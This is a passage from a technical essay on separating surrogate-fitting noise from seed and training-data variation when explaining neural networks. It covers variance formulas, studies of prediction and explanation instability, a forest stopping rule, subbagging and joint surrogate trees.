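With 1,000 inputs, fitting noise hides nearly all of the difference between the networks. With 100,000 inputs, the root of each network's surrogate tree is reproducible, but the roots for two networks still match only half the time. The share of variation due to fitting depends on the sample size, so an analyst should report the two together. The split test would also raise agreement within a network and leave agreement across networks at 50%.

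Exact matches between whole trees are a poor basis for this calculation. If 5% of tree pairs match within a network and 1% match across networks, the formula attributes 96% of the variation to fitting, mainly because so few trees match. Comparing the root feature, or the class each tree assigns to each applicant, is more informative.

### Reusing the same inputs

It is better to draw R sets of inputs once and have every network label all of them. An unusual set of inputs then affects all the surrogates fitted to it in a similar way, so most of its effect cancels when the analyst compares networks.

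Reusing inputs changes the formula. Suppose that 0.030 of the within-network variance of 0.040 comes from effects that a set of inputs has on every network alike. These effects shift all the per-network means equally, so they add nothing to the variance between the means. That variance would be about 0.010 + 0.010/10 = 0.011, and subtracting the full 0.004 would give 0.007, which is too low. The correct amount to subtract is the residual variance divided by R. Each residual is a surrogate's Y minus its network's mean and its input set's mean, plus the overall mean. The residual variance is the sum of the squared residuals divided by (K − 1)(R − 1).

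In this example, sharing the inputs reduces the standard deviation of the fitting noise in a comparison of two networks from 0.089 to 0.045. Comparisons of structure across networks should use only pairs of surrogates fitted to different inputs, because shared inputs would make the trees match more often and the networks look more alike than they are.

Sharing inputs also keeps the population the same across networks. If each network's generator started from that network's own training rows, differences between the populations would count as network variance. For the same reason, all the networks should share one list of candidate thresholds.

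### Training seed and training data

Two networks can differ because of the training seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training cases, or because they learned from different data. An analyst can separate these causes by adding a level of nesting, with several training samples, networks trained from several seeds on each sample, and several surrogates fitted to each network. Within one training sample, the earlier formula gives the variance due to the seed. The variance due to the data is the variance of the per-sample means minus a correction, which is the within-sample variance of the network means divided by the number of seeds per sample.

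*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) made this comparison for predictions, without surrogates. Miller and Blume simulated patients with five measurements and trained each kind of model 100 times on new data and 100 times on fixed data with new seeds. They recorded the range that held the middle 95% of each patient's predicted risks. The table gives the average width of this range for patients whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5. The network had two hidden layers and 33,841 parameters.

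| Training cases | What changed | Network | Logistic regression, random optimiser | Logistic regression, deterministic optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Data | 0.491 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| 500 | Seed only | 0.137 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 5,000 | Data | 0.154 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| 5,000 | Seed only | 0.093 | 0.105 | 0 |

Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed on networks as comparable to that of resampling the data. The seed had a smaller effect in this network. Variance grows with the square of the width, so the seed-only variance was about 8% of the variance from new data with 500 cases and 36% with 5,000. The seed matters relatively more in large data sets because extra data reduces the variance from new data faster than the variance from the seed.

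They attribute the instability to flexible models, but judging by the table, the optimiser seems to matter too. With 5,000 cases and stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on random batches of data, a six-parameter logistic regression varied more between seeds than the network did. A deterministic optimiser eliminated this variation. Before concluding that a network has many different solutions, it is worth checking whether longer training or a smaller final step size makes the results agree across seeds.

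Little of this was visible in average performance. With fixed data, the network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across seeds. Yet with 5,000 cases, networks trained with two different seeds put patients with a true risk between 0.5 and 0.6 on opposite sides of the decision threshold 11% of the time.

### Equally accurate networks that differ

Larger networks show the same pattern. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different seeds. Accuracy on the ImageNet test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but two copies gave different answers for 16%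 of the images on average.

When two networks disagree this much, surrogates that match them closely must also disagree. Suppose two loan networks disagree on 16% of inputs, and each has a surrogate that matches it on 95% of them. The surrogates must disagree with each other on at least 6% of inputs (16 − 5 − 5), however carefully the analyst fits them.

The ResNet copies disagreed more on unfamiliar images. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. On the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, pairs of copies disagreed about 24.5% of the ImageNet images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet ones. The synthetic inputs used to fit surrogates can also be unusual, especially if the analyst draws each feature independently. Two networks that nearly always agree about real applicants may often disagree on a pseudo-sample, and their surrogates will reflect that disagreement.

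D'Amour and colleagues also used a nested set of seeds. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and, for tasks that required fine-tuning, fine-tuned each copy 20 times with different seeds. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the seed at both stages. The layout matches the nested experiment, with fine-tuning runs in place of surrogate refits.

Explanations of individual predictions vary between seeds too. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed retrained networks with a new seed, a new order of training cases or a different dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They explained the predictions with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the input features, and then trained a logistic regression to tell which of two networks an explanation came from. Their consistency score is 1 if the classifier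 can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

Networks that detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays scored 0.33. On handwritten digits, single networks scored between 0 and 0.07, an ensemble of ten scored 0.22, and support vector machines, whose training has a single best solution, scored 0.94. These scores exaggerate the differences a reader would notice, because a classifier with hundreds of pixels can exploit tiny but systematic ones. A score of 0 means that the classifier can easily tell the explanations apart, but they may differ only slightly.

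Recent work extends the finding to other models. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) found that the seed's effect on explanations of language models depends on the sentence context, the classes and the task. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) reports that a vision model trained with three seeds on the same data distribution had explanations that the paper classes as aligned with one seed, had inverted explanations with another, and was not explainable with the third.

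### Varying the network and the explanation separately

Two studies come closer to the nested experiment by varying the model's seed and the explanation method's seed in turn. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) explained models for four online courses with counterfactuals, which show what would have to change about a student to change the prediction. For 100 students per course, it compared explanations from five model seeds with those from five explainer seeds. Feature importance differed greatly between model seeds but only slightly between explainer seeds.

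*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer's seed on the smaller data sets, German Credit and Diabetes. The opposite was true on the larger ACS Income and GMSC data sets. The paper suggests that limited training data makes the learned models more variable, which is consistent with the result on the smaller data sets. Neural models often varied more than others, although this depended on the data set and on which seed changed.

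Changing one seed at a time does not divide the variance exactly, because some fitting noise affects each network differently. In the earlier figures, the network contributes a variance of 0.010, and the inputs contribute 0.030 through effects common to all networks and 0.010 through effects specific to one network. Varying only the network gives 0.020 and varying only the inputs gives 0.040. These add up to 0.060 rather than the total variance of 0.050, because both include the network-specific noise. Separating that noise requires several refits for each of several networks.

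None of these studies includes that full experiment with tree, rule or additive surrogates of neural networks. Herbinger and colleagues compared four tree algorithms but measured only the total variation. The results for SHAP and counterfactuals don't transfer directly, because a tree has near ties that those methods lack. For each application, analysts therefore have to measure how much of the variation comes from the surrogate and how much from the network. A small experiment with ten networks is practical for most tabular data.

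### A stopping rule based on training noise

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker found a way to account for training noise in random forests without retraining. Their split test concerns new pseudo-samples, but their stopping rule tests whether the forest's predictions within a node differ by more than the particular training sample alone would explain. If they don't, further splits may only describe noise that the forest has learned.

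To apply the rule, the program generates ten inputs in the node and records the forest's predictions for them. It then estimates how much those predictions would vary and covary if the forest were trained on other samples, and uses a chi-squared test to compare the spread of the predictions around their mean with this estimate. The program repeats this with ten sets of inputs and averages the p-values.

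The variance estimate uses the fact that every tree in the forest learned from a known random subset of the rows. If each of m trees uses k of the n rows, the variance of a prediction is approximately

(k²/n) ζ₁ + ζₖ/m,

where ζ₁ is the covariance between the predictions of two trees that share one training row, and ζₖ is the variance of a single tree's prediction. The term with ζ₁ measures noise from the training sample, and the term with ζₖ measures noise from having a limited number of trees. To estimate the noise from the training sample, the program checks, for each row, whether trees that used it predict differently from trees that didn't. This takes no extra training.

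The published test compares the result for ten inputs with a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, but subtracting the mean leaves only nine. The 5% cut-off should be 16.9 instead of 18.3, so the published rule stops slightly too early.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker simulated data from a function with a single step, which one split describes completely. They drew 500 data sets of 1,000 noisy cases and trained a forest of 10,000 trees on each. At the 5% level, the rule allowed the first split in all but three of the data sets and never allowed another. On the depression and reoffending data, however, the trees reached their maximum depth of five levels before the p-values became large, because the forests had more structure than a tree of that depth could show.

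A network seldom comes with the variance estimate this rule needs. A single network learns from all the rows at once, so there are no subsets to compare, and no general result shows that its predictions are approximately normal with a calculable variance. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker say that their rule could work with any teacher that has such a result, but that they know of few such teachers.

Even for forests, the rule does not show whether a retrained teacher would produce the same tree. In the loan example, the difference in default probability between applicants with and without a missed payment could easily exceed the training noise, so the rule would allow a split at the root. But missed payments and card debt are nearly tied as candidates for that split, and retraining could reverse their order. A tree can therefore pass both the split test and the stopping rule and still change when the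 teacher is retrained.

Both Hooker papers leave this question open. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker say that answering it would require including the covariance of the teacher's predictions in the split test and finding a readable way to show how tree structures vary. Zhou, Xu and Hooker expect each learning algorithm to need its own method for measuring the teacher's uncertainty. They mention retraining on bootstrap samples as a brute-force alternative but warn that it may take too much computation and give inconsistent estimates.

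### Averaging networks to remove the seed

Where the bank has not yet chosen its network, it can reduce the variation at its source. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, study subbagging, which trains many models on random subsets of one data set, each with its own seed, and averages their predictions. They prove that this makes any model with predictions between 0 and 1 stable across seeds if the average includes enough models. For k inputs, two averages differ by ε or more on any of them with probability at most δ if the number of models is at least

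(ln(2k/δ) / ε²) × (4v² + 2ε/3),

where v² is the largest variance of a single model's prediction across subsets and seeds. This variance can't exceed 0.25, so there is always a safe number. For one input and ε and δ both at 0.1, it is 320. To cover 10,000 inputs at once, it is about 1,300.

They tested this on a simulated data set of 100 cases, using a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. They trained the network with 1,000 different seeds and compared the predictions for one new case. Without averaging, 75% of pairs of seeds gave probabilities more than 0.1 apart. When they averaged the predictions of 320 networks, no pair of averages differed by that much. The seed has an unusually large effect with a data set this small, and the safe number is calculated for the worst possible variance. If single predictions had a standard deviation of 0.15, averaging 47 networks would be enough.

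The guarantee applies only to predictions, so the structure of a surrogate can still change. Two averaged networks whose probabilities differ by less than 0.1 everywhere could rank two candidate splits in opposite orders when the gap in gain is 0.002. The guarantee also covers only a new seed on the same data, so a new training sample could change the result.

Subbagging might help with the stopping rule, though. An average of networks has the same form as a forest, and the variance estimate requires only each model's predictions and the rows it was trained on, so an analyst could in principle apply the same calculation to networks. But Zhou, Zhou and Hooker used 10,000 trees to keep that estimate steady, and a few hundred networks may be too few.

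### Fitting two networks together

If an analyst fitted a tree to each of two networks and compared the trees to learn where the networks differ, some of the differences between the trees would come from the fitting. The missed-payment and card-debt trees, for example, differ even though they imitate the same network.

Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, avoid this with a joint surrogate tree, which imitates two models at once. At each node, the program labels the inputs with both models, and both surrogates use the split that gives the lowest total impurity across the two sets of labels. The surrogates separate into their own branches only at a node where the best split for at least one of the models would leave only one class in each branch. The program then turns each region where the two surrogates predict different classes into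 a rule, such as "debt ratio above 0.40 and income between 30,000 and 35,000".

If both models are the same network, their labels match on every input and the two sets of branches are identical. The joint tree then correctly shows no differences.

Haldar and colleagues compared joint trees with separate ones on 13 data sets, using two pairs of models for each data set and at most six levels of splits. Separate trees needed an average of 337 rules to describe the differences between two models, while joint trees needed 21. About the same share of predicted disagreements were real with both methods, but joint trees had 23% lower recall, which is the share of real disagreements that the rules find.

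The pairs in these experiments were mostly different kinds of model, such as a network and a decision tree. Two networks that differ only in their seed may disagree on far fewer inputs, and joint trees did worst on pairs that rarely disagreed. In the eight data sets the paper reports in most detail, four pairs disagreed on at most 11% of cases. Joint trees found 2% to 17% of those disagreements, while separate trees found 15% to 36%. A joint tree that shows no difference between two seeds is therefore weak evidence that the networks agree, and the analyst should first measure their disagreement directly.

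Haldar and colleagues also offer a refinement step that splits further only in regions where the surrogates disagree. It increased the rules' precision by about 11% but reduced recall by another 15%.

Joint trees can still have near ties at their shared splits, so an analyst should refit the joint tree several times to see which rules recur. The analyst can also test a single rule without refitting, by generating new inputs that satisfy it and counting how often the two networks disagree on them.
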